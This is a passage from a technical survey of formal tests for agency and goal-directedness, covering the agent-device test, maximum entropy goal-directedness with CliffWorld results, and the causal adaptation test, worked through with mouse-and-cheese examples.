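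With an unrealistically short planner of 10 bits, the probability that the system is an agent could never rise above 0.999, however long it pursued one goal flawlessly. A realistic planner would be longer and the cap much higher, but more evidence still could not raise the cap. Moreover, the "device" that predicted the system's behavior as well as the agent explanation did would be a planner with a goal, which is what most people mean by an agent.

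Orseau and colleagues therefore offer as an alternative the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. It penalises programs for running time as well as length. In the version that Filan and colleagues propose, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^−ℓ/t, so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit. A planner that checks every sequence of ten moves, with four options for each move, has about a million sequences to check, which reduces its weight as much as adding about 20 bits. A simple reflex rule runs quickly, so its penalty is very small. The speed prior thus heavily penalises an agent disguised as a device, and since total running time grows with the trajectory, the cap is no longer fixed.

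The speed prior also has the advantage of being computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior. But Filan and colleagues prove that neither their version nor Schmidhuber's is computable in polynomial time, so neither is practical for long trajectories. The maze experiments used neither prior.

Penalising only devices for running time creates the opposite bias, in favour of agents. The agent mixture has no penalty for the time spent planning, and a utility function can reward a system for doing exactly what some device would do. An observer could thus avoid the penalty by rewriting any slow device as an agent, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. This would lower the initial weight of a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. They do not derive or test the factor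 of two, and it penalises natural goals as well as contrived ones.

### Too few choices

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections to the agent-device test. One is that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description of a system's behaviour if that description is already as short as possible. For example, if a system makes a single choice between two actions, its policy takes one word to describe.

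Under the formulas, for one step with two possible actions, one of which is best, the agent and device likelihoods are both 1/2 whichever action the system takes. The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at its prior of 0.5.

A longer trajectory does not by itself help distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose that a mouse chooses between left and right ten times, the only candidate goal is to get the cheese, and the cheese is always on the left. If the mouse always goes left, the agent and device explanations both have a likelihood of 1/11. After 1,000 such choices, both likelihoods would be 1/1,001. They stay equal because a cheese-seeker and a left-turning device would both go left every time.

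Moving the cheese between trials helps distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the cheese is on the left in five trials and on the right in five, and the mouse gets it every time. The agent likelihood is still 1/11. A device that can see the cheese now has two contexts to learn, each with a likelihood of 1/6, for a total of 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.77, rising to 0.96 after 100 trials split evenly. So the objection is correct for a single choice and for any number of identical choices, but it weakens when the situation varies.

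Another flaw is that, with only two actions, a mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same agent likelihood as one that always gets it. If the mouse avoids the cheese in all ten trials, every move is an error, but there is only one wrong action, so the probability of choosing it, given an error, is 1 at each step. The agent likelihood is then 1/11, the same as for ten correct moves. The cause is the assumption that all error rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, which includes agents that nearly always do the opposite of what they want. With four actions the problem mostly disappears, because an agent that always errs has three wrong actions to choose from, which makes any particular sequence of ten errors 3^10 = 59,049 times less likely.

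The general formula leaves the prior over error rates open, so an observer can fix this by allowing only rates below one half. The likelihood of always getting the cheese then rises to 0.18, and the likelihood of always avoiding it drops to about 0.00009. The observer can list cheese avoidance as a separate goal.

### A rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues also object that a test that considers only what a system actually does may classify an object as an agent when it is optimal by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, though it isn't trying to stop anything.

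The ten-step example shows that this can happen. Suppose the observer thinks the rock has four options at each step (lie still, roll upstream, roll downstream or turn) and includes "block the water" among four candidate goals. Lying still is the single best action for that goal and is never best for the other three. The numbers are then the same as for the straight corridor, so after ten steps the observer assigns probability 0.87 to the rock being an agent. Observing for longer makes the error worse, raising the probability to 0.998 after 100 steps.

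This mistake arises partly because the device model treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely, and so gives no special weight to doing the same thing every time. If the observer reserved 5 per cent of the device mixture for the rule "always lie still", the probability of an agent would be about 0.3 after ten steps and 0.05 after 100. The Solomonoff prior would have a similar effect, because that rule is a very short program. Either change would prevent the mistake for rocks, but not for a system whose complicated behaviour happens to suit some simple goal.

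A change in the environment gives much better evidence. Suppose that after ten steps someone widens the pipe, so that the rock would have to roll downstream to a narrower stretch to block the water. The rock lies still for another ten steps. Half its moves are now errors if its goal is to block the water, and the probability that the rock is an agent falls to about two in 100 million.

The system has to be able to notice the change. A plumber who had not heard about the wider pipe might carry on as before, and would then look as much like a device as the rock does. The general form of the agent-device test can allow for this because it lets an agent plan with an imperfect model of its environment and learn as it goes. In the maze experiments, however, the agent always knows the map.

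*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a related argument about bad luck. The best poker player at the table may lose because of the cards, so an observer also needs to consider what the player would have achieved with a different hand. The agent-device test handles this case better than it handles the rock, because it scores moves instead of results. A player who always made the best available play would score well even after losing every hand. But the test can only score moves that the system made, so if the pipe never changes width by itself, someone has to widen it to see how the system responds.

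## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Unlike the agent-device test, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) needs no prior probabilities or set of rival devices. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's criterion of predictive success and compare a goal's predictions only with uniform guessing.

### The most random policy at each level of success

An observer can't use a utility function to predict a system's behaviour without assuming something about how well the system pursues it. If the observer assumed perfection, a single miss would rule out getting the cheese as the goal of a mouse that succeeds eight times in ten. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of success, from the lowest average utility that any policy could achieve to the highest. Many policies may reach the same level, and the observer picks the most random of them.

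Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is the sum of −p × log p over the options, where p is each option's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a choice with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has 0.50 nats, and a choice whose outcome is certain has zero.

Picking the policy with the highest entropy avoids adding extra assumptions, for instance that the mouse likes the left as well as cheese. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention another justification. If an adversary could choose the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts, predicting with the maximum entropy distribution would give the smallest expected loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. They also explain that the calculation should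 count only the randomness of the system's choices, given what it has observed so far, because counting the randomness of the outcomes as well would favour risky actions just because their results are unpredictable.

The observer now has one most-random policy for each level of success. The remaining steps are to find the one that best predicts the real policy, and to subtract the score that uniform guessing would get:

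MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the real policy, π′ ranges over the most-random policies, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions. E_π is the average when the system follows π. An observer who has recorded trajectories but not the policy can average over the trajectories.

### The mouse in numbers

One possible utility function for the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, the most-random policies have the same form as in inverse planning, with each action's probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Under these policies, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). This is one half at β = 0. At β = log 2, about 0.69, it is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8, which matches the mouse's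 actual behaviour exactly.

The average log probability under this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Under uniform guessing, it is log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

These figures measure evidence. Over ten choices, 0.19 nats per choice add up to 1.9 nats, and e^1.9 is about 7, so eight successes in ten were about 7 times as probable under the 0.8 policy as under random movement.

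MEG counts regular behaviour only to the extent that the goal accounts for it. For example, a mouse that always goes left is entirely predictable, but it scores zero with respect to the cheese. It gets the cheese half the time, so assuming that it seeks or avoids the cheese, to any degree, predicts its moves no better than a coin flip.

But uniform guessing is a weak baseline. The leaf in a draught drifts east with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. Suppose its goal is due east, and a step is worth +1 if it brings the leaf nearer and −1 if it takes the leaf further away. For a single step, the leaf then scores 0.45 nats out of a possible 1.39, more than the cheese-seeking mouse. The agent-device test would at least compare the goal with a rule about the wind, but MEG does not. A high MEG score therefore means that the goal predicts well, but a simple mechanical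 rule might predict just as well.

### What the theorems guarantee

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which outcomes an agent prefers or the relative strength of those preferences. A score for goal-directedness shouldn't change either, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG doesn't. Scores do change under a common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, which fixes β at 1 and puts the utility function straight into the formula. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling every utility improves the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. For a mouse that gets it 80 per cent of the time, doubling lowers the average to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. In MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the prediction stays the same.

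The theorem also covers multiplication by a negative number, so a mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 has β = −log 2 and gets the same score, 0.19, as one that seeks it with that probability. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different scale: 1 for a system that makes full use of its capabilities, 0 for random performance and a negative number for anything worse. This measure also divides by capability, which separates motivation from ability. A clumsy builder that does its best can score 1 without building the best tower, whereas under MEG its mistakes lower its score whatever their cause.

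MEG is never negative, because the maximum-entropy policies used for prediction include choosing at random, so the best prediction is at least as good as guessing. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy for the goal or the only worst one. The maximum is 6.9 nats for ten choices between two actions, but only 0.69 for a single choice. Scores from problems of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and a low score in a small problem may mean only that the system had few chances to show a goal.

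Easy goals yield little evidence because more than one policy is optimal for them. Suppose a mouse has four possible moves and always makes one that achieves the goal. If only one move achieves it, the mouse scores log 4, or 1.39. If two moves achieve it, the goal doesn't determine which one the mouse will choose, and the score drops to 0.69. With three it is 0.29, and with all four it is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero when none of the system's decisions can affect the utility. All policies then achieve the same average utility, so the most random of them is uniform guessing.

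The last theorem concerns intermediate steps. If a set of variables carries all of a decision's influence on some later target, and no other path connects the two, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. Suppose that a mouse survives the winter with probability 0.9 if it has cheese and 0.4 if it doesn't, and that its move affects its survival only by determining whether it gets the cheese. An observer who suspects that the mouse "really" wants to survive can give the cheese a value of 0.9 and its absence a value of 0.4. Every policy then has the same expected utility as it would with survival as the goal, so the predictions are the same, and the 80 per cent mouse scores 0.19 for both survival and cheese. A mouse may score higher for cheese than for survival if it also prefers one kind of cheese, even though the kind doesn't affect its survival.

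MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because an observer of the system's behaviour cannot distinguish them from things the system wants for their own sake. The observer need not follow consequences into the distant future, since a system that pursues something next week will also appear to pursue whatever leads to it tomorrow. The mouse example shows why the condition matters. The mouse's final position comes between its move and getting the cheese, but the cheese's location also affects both the move and whether the mouse gets the cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on each side half the time, so it scores zero with respect to position.

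### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often suspects that a system is trying to influence something but doesn't know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends content and may be trying to change its users' preferences. In such cases, the observer can name a set of target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. For the mouse and the cheese, there are effectively only three such functions: getting the cheese is better than not getting it, worse, or no different. The targets must exclude the mouse's own moves, because otherwise even the mouse that always goes left would get the full score of 0.69.

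In a Markov decision process, an algorithm called soft value iteration finds the most-random policies. Ordinary value iteration starts at the last step and works backwards, giving each action the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available afterwards. The soft version replaces "the value of the best action" with

(1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value of each action)

If the two possible next actions have values of 1 and 0, the maximum value is 1. With β = 1, the soft value is log(e + 1), or 1.31. This is the sum of 0.73, the average value a somewhat random agent would get, and a bonus of 0.58 for the entropy of its choice. With β = 10, the soft value is practically 1, and the agent almost always takes the better action.

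Only β remains to be found. Raising β improves the prediction when the real policy achieves more utility than the model, and lowering it helps when the policy achieves less. The 80 per cent mouse has an average utility of 0.6. The algorithm starts from β = 0, where the model averages zero, and raises β until the model also averages 0.6, which happens at log 2. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one.

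When the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. This search can get stuck and miss a better utility function, so the score it finds is a lower bound.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top-row squares between them are a cliff. On three moves in ten, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility scores, the network could assign any utility to each square, and the figures are averages over several runs.

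In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy except that it moved at random with probability ε.

| Probability of a random move (ε) | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
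| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

As the policy becomes more random, both scores fall towards zero, as they should, except that the known-utility score rises slightly in the last row, from 0.001 to 0.008. This may be because the score has no sign. An agent that aims for the goal but mostly stumbles might do slightly worse than one that wanders at random. If so, its score would fall to zero where the two do equally well, then rise again as the agent does worse.

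In the other experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending it along the top row and down the last column.

| Length of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score halves as the goal region grows from one square to four, because more policies do well and success becomes weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. A bigger goal doesn't always lower the score, though. It rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at one point, and no theorem rules this out. The optimal policy also changes with the region, so each row describes different behaviour as well as a different goal.

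The unknown-utility score stays high throughout. Even when the region is large, the optimal agent still heads for the nearest part of it, so a utility function that rewards only those nearer squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. The observer therefore gets strong evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal, but infers a narrower goal than the one its designers gave it.

With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3, lower than the known-utility score of 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, the best unknown-utility score can't be lower than the known-utility score, so the search must have stopped before finding it.

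With a single goal square, perfect play scores 37.8, but making one move in ten at random cuts this to 2.4. Few people would say that such an agent had almost stopped pursuing the goal. The score probably falls so far because MEG models behaviour with a maximum entropy policy, in which mistakes that lose a lot of utility are much rarer than those that lose little. This agent's random moves take it onto the cliff as readily as onto a harmless square. A few moves onto the cliff force β down, and a low β predicts the good moves badly too. In the other experiment, the neural network can find a utility function under which those moves lose less, which would explain why the score is still 26.1.

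### Empty grids, black holes and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard test the definition on variations of the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so no strategy is better than any other and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive. But MEG gives every policy in the empty grid a score of zero, since none of them affects whether the mouse gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. This is true but isn't a problem for MEG, because a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and no behaviour in an empty grid could provide any.

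MEG also gives a score of zero to a mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid, even though the mouse seems to want cheese. MEG calculates what a goal would lead a system to do from the real effects of the system's actions, and doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs about those effects. If a draught always carries the smell of cheese to the wrong side of the passage, a mouse that follows its nose will miss the cheese every time, and MEG will give it a perfect score for avoiding cheese.

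Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt whether the theorem about causal influence covers the black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. An observer could model the two moves as leading to different states with equal utility. But the score is zero whenever every policy achieves the same utility, however the observer draws the graph. The score can change only if the observer also treats the route to the black hole as a target, which makes the hypothesis about a different goal.

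Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. MEG can distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it only where the two recommend different actions. If the only cheese in the grid is cheddar, "get cheddar" and "get cheese" receive the same score. If there is cheddar at one end and brie at the other, a mouse that always picks the cheddar scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar and zero for wanting cheese in general, because either move would have got it some cheese. An observer can settle any particular question by arranging the right choice, but the choices so far always leave some further detail open. The objection therefore stands, and it applies equally to the list of goals in the agent-device test.

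In the last variation, two mice each smell the cheese, observe the other's decision and choose where to go, all at the same moment. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop, and MEG is defined only for graphs without loops. Game theory offers ways to handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Part of the difficulty comes from treating these steps as simultaneous. Real mice can respond only to what the other has already done, and a graph with a separate variable for each moment has no loop. An observer can also treat one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and score the other against it. This doesn't cover the case where one mouse would change its policy in response to a change in the other's. The environment is then no longer fixed, and scoring each mouse separately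 may miss bluffing or cooperation between them.

From these examples Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a chosen model, rather than an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues already concede much of this. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a system may score low because nobody thought to include the variable its goal concerns. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat such scores as useful tools if researchers make their assumptions explicit. The remaining disagreement is about the word "objective". Two observers who choose the same variables and environment will calculate the same score, but the definition doesn't require them to make the same choices.

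### Beyond the toy grid

MEG requires access to the system's environment. An observer can use records of behaviour in place of the real policy, but to find the most-random policies they must also know what would have happened if the system had acted differently. This is fairly easy to find out for a mouse in a laboratory, but may be impossible for a system known only from its logs.

The calculation may also be too large to carry out, because soft value iteration has to work through every state. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using a grid of 40 squares. For bigger problems they suggest sampling, which would make the lower bound on unknown-utility MEG approximate. Any such measure also relies on behaviour, which is affected by the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*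 (2026) found that agents moving through grids chose fewer optimal actions as the grids grew and the obstacles multiplied, which need not mean that the agents were less goal-directed.

MEG's most serious limit is that it averages over the situations the system's actual policy leads to, so situations the system seldom or never meets count for little or nothing. A small difference in behaviour can therefore produce a large difference in score. For example, two mice might behave identically except at a fork near the start. One enters a maze, takes the correct turn at ten junctions in a row, and scores up to 6.9 nats. The other enters a room where every path leads to the cheese and scores nothing there, although it would have made the same turns in the maze.

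For the same reason, MEG can't distinguish a goal from something that usually accompanies it, as green doors accompanied exits in the training mazes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring the score after interventions might reveal which goal is the real one, but they leave this to future work. In the maze example, the observer would have to move the green door away from the exit.

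## The causal test: does the policy change when its consequences change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if an intervention, such as moving the green door away from the exit, changed how its actions affected the world. The adaptation test is the set of experiments that checks for this.

The idea comes from Dennett's view that reasons move agents to act. Suppose a firm has no costs and sells 100 − 10P items a day at a price of P pounds. It earns most by charging £5. If its customers become more sensitive to price and buy only 100 − 20P items, the firm sells nothing at £5 and earns most at £2.50. A firm that learns of the change will cut its price, because it chose the old price to maximise profit. The rock in the pipe would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe, because stopping the water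 was not the reason for its size or position.

The agent-device test and MEG each evaluate a single policy. The adaptation test compares the policies a system would have in different circumstances, so it works even for a system that makes a single choice between two actions. The tester needs a list of variables but not a list of candidate goals, and the result depends on which variables the tester includes.

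### Variables and the rules behind them

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right (D), ends up on one of the outer squares (X), and gets the cheese or doesn't (U). The floor is icy, so it sometimes slips to the opposite side from the one it chose. Unlike the mouse in the earlier examples, this one can't tell where the cheese is before it moves, so it has to rely on experience of where the cheese usually is.

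D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, for its rule. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, given by the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it headed for. Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. D̃ is the mouse's policy. A graph that includes both kinds of variable is a mechanised causal graph.

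Picking up the mouse and putting it on the left square is an intervention on X. The mouse had already chosen where to go, so its policy stays the same. Spreading sand on the ice is an intervention on X̃, which the mouse can find out about before it chooses. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference by imagining many rounds. An intervention on a mechanism variable applies in every round, and the experimenter measures the policy once the mouse's behaviour has settled. An intervention on an object-level variable affects a single round after the behaviour has settled.

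The mouse needs time to learn that the odds have changed. Suppose heading right has led to the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and the experimenter lowers this to 30 per cent. One miss is only 2.3 times as probable under the new odds as under the old ones, whereas a run of three successes in ten rounds is about 30 times as probable. An experimenter who stopped after one or two rounds might therefore see no change in behaviour, even if the mouse cared only about cheese.

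A mechanism edge is an arrow from one mechanism variable to another. If changing the usual location of the cheese changes the mouse's policy, there is a mechanism edge from Ũ to D̃. This arrow runs from the rule for a later event to the rule for an earlier one, because the mouse gets the cheese after it moves. In earlier rounds, the mouse learned where the cheese usually is, so the arrow doesn't require causes to work backwards in time.

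Many methods of causal inference assume that mechanism edges don't exist. For example, air is colder at high altitude for the same physical reasons in every country, however mountainous, so changing the altitudes doesn't change how temperature depends on altitude. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails wherever an agent is present, and the adaptation test is in effect a search for those places.

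### The mouse on ice

The mouse can get the cheese by heading right in two ways. It can reach the right square when the cheese is there, or slip to the left square when the cheese is there instead. The probability of success is therefore

P(cheese | heads right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kenton and colleagues set p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, so heading right succeeds with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and heading left succeeds with probability 0.30. The table shows what happens under other settings.

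| Mouse goes where it heads (p) | Cheese is on the right (q) | Heading right succeeds | Heading left succeeds | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

If the cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left (the second row), an informed mouse switches to heading left. It also switches if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side (the third row). So there are mechanism edges from both Ũ and X̃ to D̃.

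Even a perfect cheese-seeker won't respond to every intervention. When q drops only to 0.6, heading right is still the better choice, so the mouse's policy stays the same. An experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the cheese made no difference to the policy, so the full test covers every possible setting.

### Cutting the move off from its effects

A system can respond to a change without having a goal. Suppose the hinges of a sluice gate corrode when the water below the gate becomes salty. If an experimenter makes that water saltier, the gate will start to move differently, so its rule has changed even though it isn't trying to do anything about salt.

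The test excludes such cases by removing the effects of the system's behaviour. If the gate's movements no longer affected the water, salt would still corrode the hinges as before. Now suppose a conveyor belt carries the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way it heads. Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left cuts the mouse's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, but heading left would do no better than heading right. A mouse that chooses its direction to get the cheese therefore has no reason to change. If it changed direction anyway, something other than the consequences of its choice would have to explain the change, as with the gate.

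Kenton and colleagues call the conveyor belt a structural mechanism intervention, which is a change to a variable's rule that stops the variable from depending on its object-level causes. Setting p to 0.5 is another example, because the mouse then ends up on either side at random. The intervention has to change the rule, so that the mouse can learn that its choice no longer matters.

The same method separates final goals from instrumental ones, which matter only as a means to something else. Suppose that the policy for V responds to the rule for W. The arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

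- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter removes W's effects on other variables.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ after the experimenter removes V's effects on other variables.

In the mouse's graph, the response to the cheese's location remains after the first cut, because getting the cheese has no further effects to remove. The conveyor belt makes the second cut, and the response disappears, so the arrow from Ũ to D̃ is terminal. To test the arrow from X̃, the experimenter sets q to 0.5, which makes both squares equally likely to have the cheese. The mouse's chance of success is now 0.5 however slippery the ice is, and it stops responding to the ice because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

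The adaptation test can settle whether a mouse wants cheese for its own sake or only to survive the winter, which MEG leaves open. The experimenter guarantees the mouse enough other food that cheese makes no difference to its survival. If the mouse then stops following the cheese, it wanted cheese only as a means of survival. If it keeps following the cheese, cheese is a final goal, perhaps alongside survival. However, a mouse that hasn't noticed the extra food would also keep following the cheese, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that cheese is a final goal.

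### From experiments to a labelled graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into two algorithms. The discovery algorithm finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair, and checks whether the other responds. Because the rest are fixed, each arrow represents a direct influence. The experimenter then makes the two kinds of cut to find which mechanism edges are terminal.

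The labelling algorithm turns the result into a game graph, which marks each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable and shows which agent each decision and utility belongs to. A decision is a variable whose rule responds to something for the sake of its effects, and a utility is a variable that some decision responds to for its own sake. Everything else is chance. In compact form, the whole procedure is:

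1. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, fix all the others and vary W. If the distribution of V changes under any setting of the others, draw W → V.
2. Mark an arrow W̃ → Ṽ as terminal if the response survives cutting W off from its effects and disappears when V is cut off from its own.
3. For each terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility. Label all remaining object-level variables as chance.
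4. Give decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects their mechanism variables, whichever way the arrows point.

For the mouse, this gives one agent with one decision (its direction) and one utility (the cheese). The mouse's position is a chance variable. For the rock, no mechanism variable responds to any other, so the result is an ordinary causal graph with no agent.

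The label "utility" identifies what a system cares about, but not whether the system seeks or avoids it. When the cheese moved, a mouse that always avoided cheese would switch direction just as reliably as one that always sought it, so the experimenter would draw the same arrows for both.

The procedure can require a very large number of experiments. In the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' announcement of the paper, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of ordered pairs does grow that way, and the mouse's six variables have 30. But each pair may need a separate experiment for every combination of settings of the remaining variables. If every variable had only two possible values, each pair would have 16 combinations with six variables and 262,144 with twenty. MacDermott and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretical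 for this sort of reason. Kenton's coauthor Everitt replied in the discussion that its main value is to clarify concepts, which an experiment can do even if nobody carries it out.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct game graph for any system that satisfies five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility that it can affect, and the paths from decisions to utilities form one connected group per agent, with no links between groups.
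2. Every agent responds optimally to every intervention, choosing the policy that gives it the highest expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanism variables with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, so long as the dependence is deterministic.

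The proof constructs an experiment for each decision. The experimenter takes a path of arrows from the decision to a utility and makes each variable on it copy the one before. The utility then equals the decision, which is 0 or 1, so an optimal agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent switches to 0, which shows that the policy responds to the rule for the utility. After the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies are equally good, and the third assumption ensures that the agent doesn't switch arbitrarily. The proof also covers variables that are not utilities. When such a variable has no further effects, changing its rule can't change any agent's expected utility, so no optimal agent responds.

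The proof relies on the fourth assumption, not a comparable argument, to rule out variables that look like decisions but aren't. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments can sort the parts of a system that consists of optimal agents and passive parts, but not that anything that passes the test is an agent in some independent sense. Kenton and colleagues could reply that they are proposing a definition of agency, and that a definition needs to be useful and fit clear cases. The firm and the rock are meant to show that theirs does.

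The second assumption is by far the most demanding. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) studies a decision-maker that responds optimally to all changes in individual variables and to all random mixtures of such changes. It proves that, under some further conditions, the decision-maker's policies almost always contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. A system that fully satisfied the assumption would therefore have to respond as if it had a complete causal model of whatever bears on its goal, which no mouse or firm comes close to doing.

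The test can still detect agents that aren't optimal. A mouse that heads right 60 per cent of the time when right is better, and 40 per cent of the time when left is better, has a policy that responds to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give looser conditions under which the procedure will find a decision. The model must include a utility, or a variable on the way to it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make interventions that change the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions, though, the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they aren't. The main drawback of dropping optimality is therefore that the labels become less trustworthy, as with the mouse that hadn't noticed its extra food.

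### An actor and its critic

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, show what the test can add to a modeller's intuition. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. That action leads to a new state of the world, which determines the actual reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is minus the squared difference between the predicted and actual rewards.

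Suppose there are two actions, and the critic correctly predicts rewards of 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so the actor takes the first. The experimenter then changes the world so that the first action leads to a reward of 1. If the critic's predictions are held at 5 and 3, the actor still takes the first action, because it chooses based only on the predictions, and the critic's squared error is now 16. If the critic can update, it lowers its first prediction to 1, and the actor then switches to the second action.

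A mechanism edge therefore runs from the rule for the state to the critic's policy, but not to the actor's policy, because the actor responds to the world only through the critic. The labelling algorithm identifies two agents, an actor trying to get high predictions and a critic trying to make accurate ones.

Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a reasonable modeller might treat only the critic as an agent and draw the actor as part of its environment. A standard method for reading incentives from such graphs then implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. This is wrong, because the system as a whole learns to influence the reward. The adaptation test prevents the mistake by showing that the actor's choice is also a decision. But it doesn't supply a correct analysis, because the method for reading incentives works only for single agents.

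Kenton and colleagues suggest that a simpler graph, without the critic, would also be accurate. It contains one agent, which chooses actions to get reward. They give no argument for this, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply a proof. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the same results under corresponding interventions:

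P_detailed(τ(outcomes) | intervention) = P_coarse(outcomes | ω(intervention))

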